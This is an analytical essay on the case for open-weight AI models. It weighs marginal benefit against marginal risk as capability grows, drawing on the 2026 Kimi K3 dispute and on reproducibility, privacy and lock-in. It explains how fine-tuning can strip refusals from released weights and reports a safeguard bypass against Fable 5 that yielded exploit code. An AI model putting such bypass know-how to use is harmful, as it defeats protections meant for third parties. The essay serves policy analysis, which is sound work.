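# Arguments for open model weights and how their strength changes with capability

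## Open weights and the case made for them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that combines them with whatever a user types in. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to bring the model's output closer to the examples in its training data. In symbols, a language model is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about such releases, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight, which is small enough to fit on one consumer hard drive.

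Most of what a developer pays for in training ends up in the model's weights file. A developer releases *open weights* when it publishes this file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. If it instead keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests through its own website or programming interface, the model is *closed*. Open weights differ somewhat from open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means public data, code and methods, while many "open" AI releases include little beyond the weights. Outsiders can use and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

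### What a download allows

A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer sees each request, may log or decline it, and can replace or retire the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own hardware without sending prompts to anyone else, and the developer can't refuse their requests. They can also keep one exact version for as long as they like. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used AI models to simulate survey respondents, compares a closed model with an open-weight one partly because a hosted commercial version can change between runs. Holders of the weights can examine the model's internal calculations, which a service normally hides, and fine-tune the model by training it further on their own material. They can also pass the file on or build a paid service around it. On the day K3's weights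 came out, Willison counted seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

Few people could run K3 at home. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) working together, so in practice "anyone can run it" means anyone who can buy or rent that hardware. K3's licence also requires larger businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. But Moonshot would have to enforce the licence through the courts, because nothing in the model file enforces it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

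A developer also cannot undo the release of model weights. It can delete the file from its own page, but copies that others have downloaded keep working, and a later correction changes a copy only if its owner installs it.

Safeguards are the harder matter, and it helps to see where they sit. Some sit outside the weights: filters that screen incoming requests, monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, the power to close an account. When the weights leave, these stay behind on the developer's servers. Others sit inside, because the developer has trained the model to turn down, say, a request for help with a nerve agent. That habit of refusal is a particular setting of $\theta$, and whoever holds $\theta$ can go on training it. One step of fine-tuning is

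$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's outputs lie from the outputs the new trainer wants, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which that distance grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the new trainer picks an $L$ that counts refusals as errors and repeats the step often enough, the refusals fade. It is the same kind of arithmetic that put them there. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and they add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

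### The dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot opened K3 to users of its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Until then, K3 was in effect a closed model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. They could still test it, and the early results unsettled American companies and officials. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that it ranked third on one independent index of general ability and first on a ranking of front-end coding.

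Its hacking skills were more modest. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average. The best American closed models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off, reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on such tests, reached 11. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The tests were few, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The UK institute had already warned, in a passage that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted, that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's leading capabilities may circulate without the safeguards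 of closed models. (Clark works at Anthropic.)

Washington had already considered restrictions in 2025, when the Commerce Department weighed adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively bar American companies from using their models without a licence. The White House also weighed an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials wary of regulation killed both ideas. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that K3 revived the push. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert, large-scale *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. VOA's *US curbs on overseas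 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) later reported that Moonshot had attributed K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation. The administration said that it still supported open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could be groundwork for action against Chinese firms alone.

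On 22 July, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, a trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups that depend on cheap foreign models. Two days later 25 companies and organisations published a broader open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention Moonshot or China. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX also joined. By 3 August Microsoft, which hosts the list, counted more than 270 signatories.

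Anthropic declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, that such models are "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities, and that he agreed with much of the letter, including its points on access, competition and customer control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he called for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported accusations, from the White House adviser David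 Sacks among others, that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Signatories such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, had commercial reasons of their own.

The feared ban had not come by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Washington instead targeted access to computing power. A rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA reported in December that the rule could delay the next flagship models from Moonshot and its rival Zhipu, which makes GLM.

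### The arguments in the letter

The signatories make their case in this order:

1. Open-source software, which critics once doubted, now supports most of the internet and much of government. AI offers the United States a similar choice.
2. American leadership will depend on how widely AI spreads through the economy, and one leading model will not settle it.
3. Open weights widen access. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own, and can save the most expensive models for the problems that need them.
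4. Open weights strengthen competition among model developers and also among cloud, chip and application companies. That lowers costs and spreads the gains.
5. Open weights give customers control over their data and over where they run a model, and they protect customers from dependence on a single provider.
6. Open weights carry real risks, because a developer cannot control them after release. Prohibition is still the wrong response, since attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable capability.
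7. Closed models are not safe by default. Attackers can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure.
8. Openness may itself be a route to safety, because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards.
9. Policymakers should fund computing and shared tools, and should avoid premature restrictions that stifle competition or push innovation overseas.
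10. Distillation is a legitimate and common technique. Targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models.

Item 6 contains a point on which the two sides agree. The signatories and Amodei both accept that nobody can call released weights back.

### Terms

The rest of the argument turns on a handful of terms, which keep the same meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
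|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and modify them; training data and code may stay private | Kimi K3 since 27 July 2026 |
| Closed model | A model that people reach only through its developer's own service or interface, which the developer can monitor, change or withdraw | Claude Fable 5 |
| Frontier | The most capable models in existence at a given time, open or closed | In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
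| Lag | The time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one | A closed model first solves a task in March and an open-weight model first solves it in July: four months |
| Marginal risk | The harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools | In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the attack on average and K3 reached step 17, so on this measure K3's weights add an average of six steps to what open models already offered |
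| Marginal benefit | The good a release adds beyond what closed access or an existing open model already provides | A researcher who must rerun an experiment on the identical model gains from open weights, but gains nothing from a second open model that does the same job |
| Capability-independent argument | An argument for open weights whose premises stay true whether the model is weak or strong | A hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patient records to a vendor |
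| Futility claim | The claim that withholding a model achieves little because others will soon release its equal | "If we hold this back, a rival will publish something as good by spring" |
| Adaptation claim | The claim that early, wide access lets society build defences before more capable models arrive | Companies use this year's open models to find and repair flaws that next year's models could exploit |
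| Adaptation window | The time defenders have between first learning of a capability and its becoming available to everyone | The "short window" in the UK institute's warning |
| Dangerous capability | An ability that could materially help cause severe harm, chiefly in cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control | Writing an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on a target: K3 managed it on none of 41 test tasks, the strongest closed models on 20 |

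### Some model, or the most capable one

Even if all ten items in the letter are true, it does not follow that a developer should publish its strongest model. A small firm that wants cheap software to sort invoices and the freedom to change suppliers can get both from a decent open model well behind the frontier. For this firm, the access and control arguments are reasons for *some* open-weight model to exist. The defence argument is different, because if defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, they need better models whenever attackers' tools improve, and an open model from two years ago will not be enough.

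The letter gives no level of capability at which its case weakens. Amodei accepts much of that case for models without dangerous capabilities and wants the rest decided by testing, so the disagreement is mostly about the most capable models. A developer or regulator therefore has to ask whether each argument supports releasing the most capable model or only releasing some model. If it supports releasing the most capable one, they also have to ask whether the marginal benefit grows as fast as the marginal risk.

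## Sorting the arguments by what they assume about capability

Most arguments for open weights reach the reader as a benefit followed by a verdict: openness protects privacy, so developers should publish. The steps in between are missing, and the assumptions about capability are usually among them. It helps to write the argument out. Take the hospital that wants to keep its patient records in-house:

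1. The hospital must not send patient records to an outside company.
2. A model with open weights can run on the hospital's own machines.
3. The hospital has work on those records that a model could usefully do.
4. So the developer should publish the weights of its new model.

Premises 1 and 2 hold for weak and strong models alike. Premise 3 requires a model with some competence, though perhaps not much. The conclusion is about one particular model, but no premise mentions that model.

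The *substitution test* catches this. It replaces the model in question, M, with the best open model already available, O, and checks whether the argument still gives a reason to release M. With O in M's place, premise 1 stands, premise 2 is true, and premise 3 is probably true, since O can presumably summarise notes or draft a discharge letter. So the hospital can already get the promised benefits from O. The argument now reaches its conclusion only if premise 3 is narrowed to say that M does well at some useful work on the records that O does badly. Perhaps M notices dangerous drug combinations that O misses. The developer can check for such a difference by running both models on the same test cases.

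A closed model can also substitute for M if the hospital's regulator would accept a vendor's promise of confidentiality. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) dismisses such promises as "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of never sending the data. For a hospital that agrees, O is the only alternative to M, while a hospital that would accept such promises can also use the best closed model and so gains less from M.

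So the privacy argument does not depend on capability, and it passes the test as a reason for some adequate open model to exist. How much it strengthens the case for releasing M depends on how far M is ahead of existing open models.

### Three quantities behind one word

When people call a model capable, they can mean one of three things, one of which is how far ahead it is. Here $c$ is a model's score on some ability and $F$ is the best closed model.

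- *Absolute capability*, $c_M$, is what the new model can do.
- Its *advance*, $c_M - c_O$, is its distance from the best existing open model.
- Its *gap*, $c_F - c_M$, is its distance from the closed frontier. (The lag measures something similar in months.)

The simulated 32-step attack that British and American testers set for Kimi K3 gives a figure for all three in one ability. K3's absolute capability was 17 steps, its advance over GLM-5.2 was 6 and its gap to the best closed models was 11.5. Advance and gap always add up to the distance between O and F, here 17.5, so a larger advance leaves a smaller gap. Absolute capability can change while the other two stay the same. If every model had gone three steps further, K3's advance and gap would not change, but an attacker with an open model would reach step 20.

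A single score for general ability is not enough here, because the figures differ from task to task. K3, for example, led at front-end coding but not at hacking. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that risk also varies by task. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in sexual imagery of real people made without consent, even though many of the image models could run on a phone.

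### Net value

Kapoor and colleagues built their paper around marginal risk. Their procedure names a threat, sets out the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states its assumptions. They concede that this is not a complete way to decide on a release, since it neither trades marginal benefit against marginal risk nor counts the cost of holding a model back. The missing step is a subtraction:

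$$V = \Delta B - \Delta R$$

$V$ is the net value of releasing M, $\Delta B$ its marginal benefit and $\Delta R$ its marginal risk.

To see what moves $\Delta B$, consider one user. Let $v_O$, $v_M$ and $v_F$ be what the work of each model is worth to them, and let $w$ be the extra they would pay to hold the weights themselves, for privacy, price or independence. Before the release they can choose between $v_O + w$ and $v_F$. Afterwards they can also have $v_M + w$. Their gain is whatever this exceeds the better of the old options by, which works out as

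$$\min\{\,v_M - v_O,\;\; w - (v_F - v_M)\,\}$$

or zero if that is negative. The left-hand term is the advance, valued by the user. The right-hand term is the value of openness less the gap.

Suppose O is worth 60, M 75 and F 90. The hospital, which can't use a closed service at all, has an enormous $w$ and gains the full advance of 15. A software firm with $w = 20$ has been using the closed model, which is worth 90 to it, because O is worth only 80. M is worth 95 to the firm, so it switches and gains 5. A firm with $w = 10$ stays with the closed model and gains nothing. If M is instead worth 85, the hospital gains 25, the software firm gains 15, and the last firm switches and gains 5. As the gap shrinks, users who had preferred the closed model start to benefit from open ones. This is roughly the claim in the AI Frontiers commentary that if useful applications need frontier models, users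 need open models that are equally capable. The sum over users leaves out gains to others, such as lower prices at closed providers or published safety findings, so an assessor has to add those.

For the risk term, let $h(c)$ be the harm to expect when would-be attackers have capability $c$, and $c_0$ the most they can get without the release:

$$\Delta R = h(c_M) - h(c_0)$$

Often $c_0$ equals $c_O$, but it is higher if attackers can reliably get round a closed model's safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they can't. The advance determines how far along the curve the release moves attackers, and absolute capability determines which part of the curve they are on. A six-step advance is a nuisance if it takes an attack from step 1 to step 7, but it completes an attack that had reached step 26. Better defences lower the whole curve, so the same release can be less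 dangerous two years later.

The two terms therefore respond differently when the whole field improves at the same pace. The advance and the gap stay the same, and so does $\Delta B$ as written, but $\Delta R$ now depends on a new part of the curve that may be much steeper. I don't think this settles the matter against openness, because an equal advance may also be worth more at a higher level of capability. For example, a slightly better model may matter more to a drug chemist once models are good enough for chemistry. Which of the two grows faster is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over the strongest models is about the answer.

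### The arguments sorted

The table below lists nine common arguments and the premise each depends on. The last column assumes that M improves while every other model stays the same, so M's absolute capability and advance rise and its gap shrinks.

| Argument | Premise that carries it | Quantity it depends on | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeating an experiment takes the identical model, and a hosted model may change or disappear | None of the three | Constant |
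| Privacy | A model on the user's own machines sends data to nobody | None of the three | Constant |
| Lock-in | A customer who holds the weights can change hosts, and no vendor can withdraw the model | None of the three | Constant |
| Innovation | Outsiders who can alter a model build things that its developer would not | Advance | Growing |
| Outside research | Some faults appear only in the strongest models, and finding them takes the weights | Gap | Growing |
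| Defence | Attackers can already get something stronger than O, and defenders can't | Advance | Growing, unless attackers gain more from M than defenders do |
| Spread of power | Whoever alone controls the strongest models gains power over everyone else | Gap | Growing |
| Futility | Somebody else will soon publish M's equal | Gap | Weakening, since fewer rivals can match a model near the frontier |
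| Adaptation | Society learns from each release in time to prepare for the next | Absolute capability and advance | Weakening, since a larger jump leaves less time and mistakes cost more |

"Constant" describes an argument's premise. How much a constant argument adds to the case for a particular release still varies with the advance, as in the hospital example.

The defence argument works only if attackers have access to something stronger than O, for example by evading a closed model's safeguards or building their own model. If they have nothing better than O, defenders can already match them with O, and publishing M upgrades both sides at once. The premise in the defence row is therefore more specific than the one advocates usually give, which is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need it too.

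The access argument in the July letter on Microsoft's site is also weaker if people can use O instead of M. O may already be good enough for everyday work, so the case for publishing a stronger M rests on what the letter calls "genuine frontier problems".

The argument that open models spread power depends on a small gap between open and closed models, and somebody has to pay for closing it. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, counts pluralism and less concentrated power among the good reasons for open models, but asks where the money for training will come from. If the accusations of distillation are right, he notes, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". They would then follow the closed frontier and might have trouble replacing it.

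### Earlier versions of the test

Before the dispute over weights began, Bostrom (2017) asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* what more openness would do "on the margin". By openness he meant mainly the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and ideas. He thought almost any increase would be desirable in the near term, but he worried about the final stretch before extremely advanced AI, when shared methods would leave the leading developers close together. If making such a system controllable took six months of extra work after everything else worked, a developer with rivals just behind it would lose its lead by doing that work.

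Bostrom added that if that final stretch is a long way off, whatever a lab publishes today would have spread by then anyway, so publishing it now does little harm. This is a substitution argument applied over time, and it suggests starting open and closing when the critical period comes. But Bostrom saw that if a developer can reverse its openness, that openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons to want openness. He also noted that closed developers may find it easier to open up than open ones to close, in which case starting open gives up an option. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights it has released, though it can always keep its next model closed.

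Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used the term *counterfactual possession* for how far attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. A state whose own researchers could develop a method for generating propaganda gains little from its publication, and a platform such as Facebook, which has many AI researchers of its own, likewise gains little as a defender. They concluded that publication seemed to improve security less in AI than in computer security, where a disclosed flaw is often patched quickly.

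In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to the release of large models. They explained that they chose "highly capable" over "frontier" because the frontier moves, so some systems behind it will still be able to do serious harm and call for caution. In the terms used here, they tied risk to absolute capability rather than to the gap.

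For benefits, they instead put closed access in M's place. They asked how much outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control a developer could deliver without publishing the weights, through research interfaces, downloads for vetted groups or rewards for people who report faults. They found that open release did most for people building applications and less for advancing the frontier, which takes computing power, data and talent that few outsiders have. Research into models' inner workings gained little from access to the very largest models, because its methods did not yet scale to them. That was in 2023, and an assessor would have to check whether it still holds. Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models should not be open, "at least not initially", and that greater social resilience might later make their release safe.

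### Errors the sorting exposes

The easiest mistake to make is mixed accounting, which counts risks at the margin but benefits in total. Direct studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy are scarce, so Özcan and colleagues infer a possible value from neighbouring fields. They cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and a study that puts the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of GDP. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, and they do not use the totals to justify any one release. Comparing those totals with the marginal risk of a single model M would credit M with the value of software such as Linux, which will exist whether or not M is released.

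The same mistake happens in reverse. Kapoor and colleagues point to the finding that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens with pandemic potential. That information was already on the public internet, so the finding alone did not establish added risk. They examined seven misuse studies and found that six had not fully analyzed added risk, but noted that this did not make those studies wrong.

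An argument for openness can fail to justify a particular release and still identify a benefit, though critics sometimes treat it as refuted. Counting the hospital's substitutes for M reduces M's benefit from the whole value of private AI to the value of catching a few more dangerous prescriptions, but that smaller benefit still belongs in $\Delta B$. Closed alternatives also reduce a benefit without necessarily removing it, and Seger and colleagues admit that the ones they propose do not make up for everything lost by not publishing.

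Confusing the gap with absolute capability is harder to spot, because for a while the two lead to the same conclusion. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was behind the closed frontier. The commentary objects that this keeps open models second-rate, but it accepts that risks behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood". That may be true, but a policy of staying a fixed distance behind still yields a stronger open model every year, and at some point the model a year behind can do what worried people about the frontier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek at least avoids relying on a single quantity, since its release tiers use two of the three.

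The substitution test has its own weakness because each release becomes the baseline O against which people judge the next. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, and each correctly reports a small marginal risk. Those risks add up to $h(c_{10}) - h(c_0)$, the total increase from the first baseline to the last model, which may be large.

The small figure is still the right one for a single developer, which controls only its own release. Bostrom similarly distinguished one lab's decision to be more open from a general rule that pushes every lab in the same direction, and he found the rule's effects harder to predict. A regulator sets a general rule. It can't take the best open model as given, because its rule will help determine the next one, so it has to weigh the total increase across successive releases.

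## Reproducibility, privacy and lock-in: arguments that hold at any capability

The arguments from reproducibility, privacy and lock-in don't depend on how capable a model is, so a critic can't answer them by pointing to what a stronger model might do. But a developer can offer substitutes for all three benefits while keeping its weights private, and the events of 2026 showed where those substitutes fail.

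### Reproducibility

Suppose one team reports that a model correctly identifies pneumonia from 85% of case notes. Another team can check that figure only by giving the same notes to the same model. If they have a copy of the weights, they can do this for as long as they keep it, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same input, apart from small differences introduced by hardware and software. This is true of both a toy model with a million weights and Kimi K3.

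A hosted model is harder to hold still. What the user gets back is roughly

$$y = g(f_\theta,\, s,\, d,\, k;\; x)$$

where $x$ is what the user typed, $s$ the hidden instructions that many providers put in front of it, $d$ the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities, and $k$ the filters that block or alter an answer. A provider can change any of these without announcing it, so a result from March may not hold in June. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. They add that outsiders can't tell on any given day whether a good answer came from the model itself or from the machinery around it.

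Some claims can be supported without later access to the model. If a closed model writes a working program, anyone can run the program. A demonstration that a model can do something also remains valid without further access. But checking how well a model performs, or how it compares with another, requires the model itself. Research on a model's internal calculations requires the weights from the start.

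Software engineering studies that use commercial models have been hard to reproduce. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat studies from two leading 2024 conferences. Of 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 would run, and none fully reproduced its published results. One had tested whether enriching prompts improved a model's code summaries. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat them. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model still available, the method kept a slight lead over the baseline for Java but now did worse for Python and PHP. Another study had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9%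 of the time. In 15 new runs, the success rate never passed 56%. The original article had not recorded which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the model.

Open weights would not have made most of those 85 articles reproducible, because 50 had published no code or data, or too little to use. Among the 18 that looked complete, retired models caused problems in at least four, but missing files and incompatible software versions caused more.

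Medicine may face the same trouble on a larger scale. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in article abstracts from 2022 to early 2026. About 78% of the mentions were of commercial closed models. In nearly 42%, the vendor had already retired the model when the article appeared or planned to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out later. The paper did not try to rerun any of the studies, so these figures measure exposure to the risk, not failed replications. A study whose model retires in 18 months can still be rerun before then. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a closed model, GPT-4o, to read the abstracts, though they recorded the exact version.

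Researchers can lose access to a hosted model soon after testing it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a month after its measurements, the service no longer offered four of the eight model variants in one of the paper's comparisons. It also reports that Johnson and Obradovich could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Readers could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could generate the data again.

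The obvious closed substitute for open weights is a pinned version, a dated release that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI makes this promise for its pinned models, though Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how far it holds in practice. A pinned version is also available only as long as the provider keeps serving it. Michaelov and colleagues say that a full substitute would let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that the provider is really doing both. They knew of no provider that met these conditions. A provider could also give vetted researchers the raw model, without its hidden instructions and filters, or even a view of its internals. The provider would still choose the researchers and the end date, and so decide who may check its claims.

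Open weights give researchers a fixed version of a model only if someone keeps a copy. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own, because a published model can also disappear from its page, and to record the software and hardware they use. Hosted services are more convenient, which discourages researchers from following this advice. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* included an open-weight model partly for its stability but accessed it through a third-party hosted service. A later team could download the weights but would have to guess the host's settings.

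### Privacy

A clinic's records stay in the building if the software that processes them runs there, whether it is a spelling checker or a frontier model, so the privacy premise holds for both. The premise does depend on who owns the machines. A clinic that rents a server to run K3 has to trust the hosting company instead of the model's developer, and has a contract with the host instead of the one it might have had with Anthropic or OpenAI.

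A 2025 paper in the journal *Radiology*, which Wolfrath and colleagues cite, found open-weight models competitive with GPT-4o at extracting findings from free-text reports on chest X-rays. A hospital can therefore keep its reports in-house for this task and lose little or no accuracy. It doesn't need a new model release, because these models were already public in early 2025.

Closed providers can promise confidentiality in a contract, and for many customers that is enough. For those who want more, there is *confidential computing*, in which the hardware prevents a machine's operator from reading the data it processes. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests the chip's signed measurement of the program in that area. If the measurement matches the expected program, the software sends the data encrypted so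 that only the protected area can decrypt it.

A provider could run a closed model this way and never see a prompt. The customer would still have to trust the chip's maker and would need a way to check that the measured program doesn't leak data by design. The provider could still withdraw the service. The case for keeping a dangerous model closed also rests partly on the developer's ability to watch for misuse, and a developer that can't read prompts has to put its filters inside the protected area or do without them. This drawback grows with capability, so developers may be less willing to offer this kind of privacy for stronger models. Users with the most sensitive work on the most capable models may then have the most trouble getting it from a closed provider.

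### Lock-in

The July letter that Nvidia and others signed warns of dependence on a single vendor and says customers could "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". A firm that has spent a year fine-tuning a hosted model loses that work when the provider retires the model. Both concerns apply at any level of capability, as long as the model is useful. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that local models keep working when the cloud or the connection to it fails.

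Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

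Those customers had done nothing to cause it. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the same. To settle the matter, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The episode is also a reproducibility case because $k$, in the notation above, had changed. A developer who ran a coding test on 10 June and repeated it on 2 July could have received some of the answers from a different model.

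The second episode was a commercial decision. Cursor makes a popular AI tool for writing software that offers models from several companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and cites past breaches by Elon Musk's companies. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days, and that Cursor would get no future models. Cursor's users stood to lose less than Cursor because, as IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out, they could still use supported OpenAI models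 in the tool through their own OpenAI accounts.

A better contract, perhaps with a year's notice or without the clause on ownership, would have helped Cursor. It could not have helped Fable 5's users, because a vendor's promise doesn't bind its government and later compensation doesn't keep a service running. Vetted access was no safer. Mythos 5's partners, whom Anthropic had selected, lost the model on the same day as everyone else, and by 30 June only a set of American organisations had it back. Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend that smaller states negotiate access guarantees, and that they hold open-weight models as a hedge.

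For most firms, the cheapest protection against losing access to a model is a second closed vendor. The June order covered two models, and a firm that lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or one of OpenAI's models the same afternoon. A second American vendor protects a European ministry less, because the US government can cut off all the leading American vendors at once.

Laws and licences can still limit the use of open weights. A downloaded copy will run after a ban, but a bank or a hospital has to obey the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume, and Washington's interest in restricting Chinese models supports the finding about political exposure. Moonshot AI's licence also requires a separate agreement with hosts whose annual revenue exceeds $20 million, so a customer who wants to change hosts depends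 partly on Moonshot's agreements with the larger hosts.

### How constant the arguments are

How much reproducibility adds to the case for releasing a model depends on the model's role in the study. Researchers who use a model as an instrument, to sort abstracts or label survey answers, can choose a good open model at the outset, so a stronger release adds only whatever accuracy it brings. When the model is itself the subject, others need that same model to check the results. A claim that Fable 5 deceives its users under pressure can be tested only on Fable 5, and the same goes for safety research on its internals, so publishing a different model, such as K3, doesn't help. The more science and policy depend on claims about the most capable models, the more it matters that outsiders can't verify them.

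Privacy matters more as people give models access to more of their data. A weak model might see one paragraph at a time, while a model that can work for hours on its own may need a firm's whole codebase, its mailboxes and its passwords. In the earlier formula for a user's gain, this raises $w$, the extra that the user would pay to hold the weights. With the earlier values of 60 for the open model O, 75 for the new model M and 90 for the closed one, the firm with $w = 10$ gained nothing from M's release. If its $w$ rises to 25, it switches to M and gains 10. At $w = 40$ it gains 15, the full difference between O and M. Like the hospital, it can't gain more than that even if $w$ rises further, because without M it would have used O.

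Size pulls the other way. Stronger models have tended to be larger, and a model too large for the user's machines breaks the privacy premise. The memory that the weights take up is

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Kimi (Moonshot's own site) and NVIDIA (2026) both list K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. By comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

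| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on a laptop | 8 billion | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Kimi K3, the part active at any one step | 104 billion | 52 GB | 104 GB |
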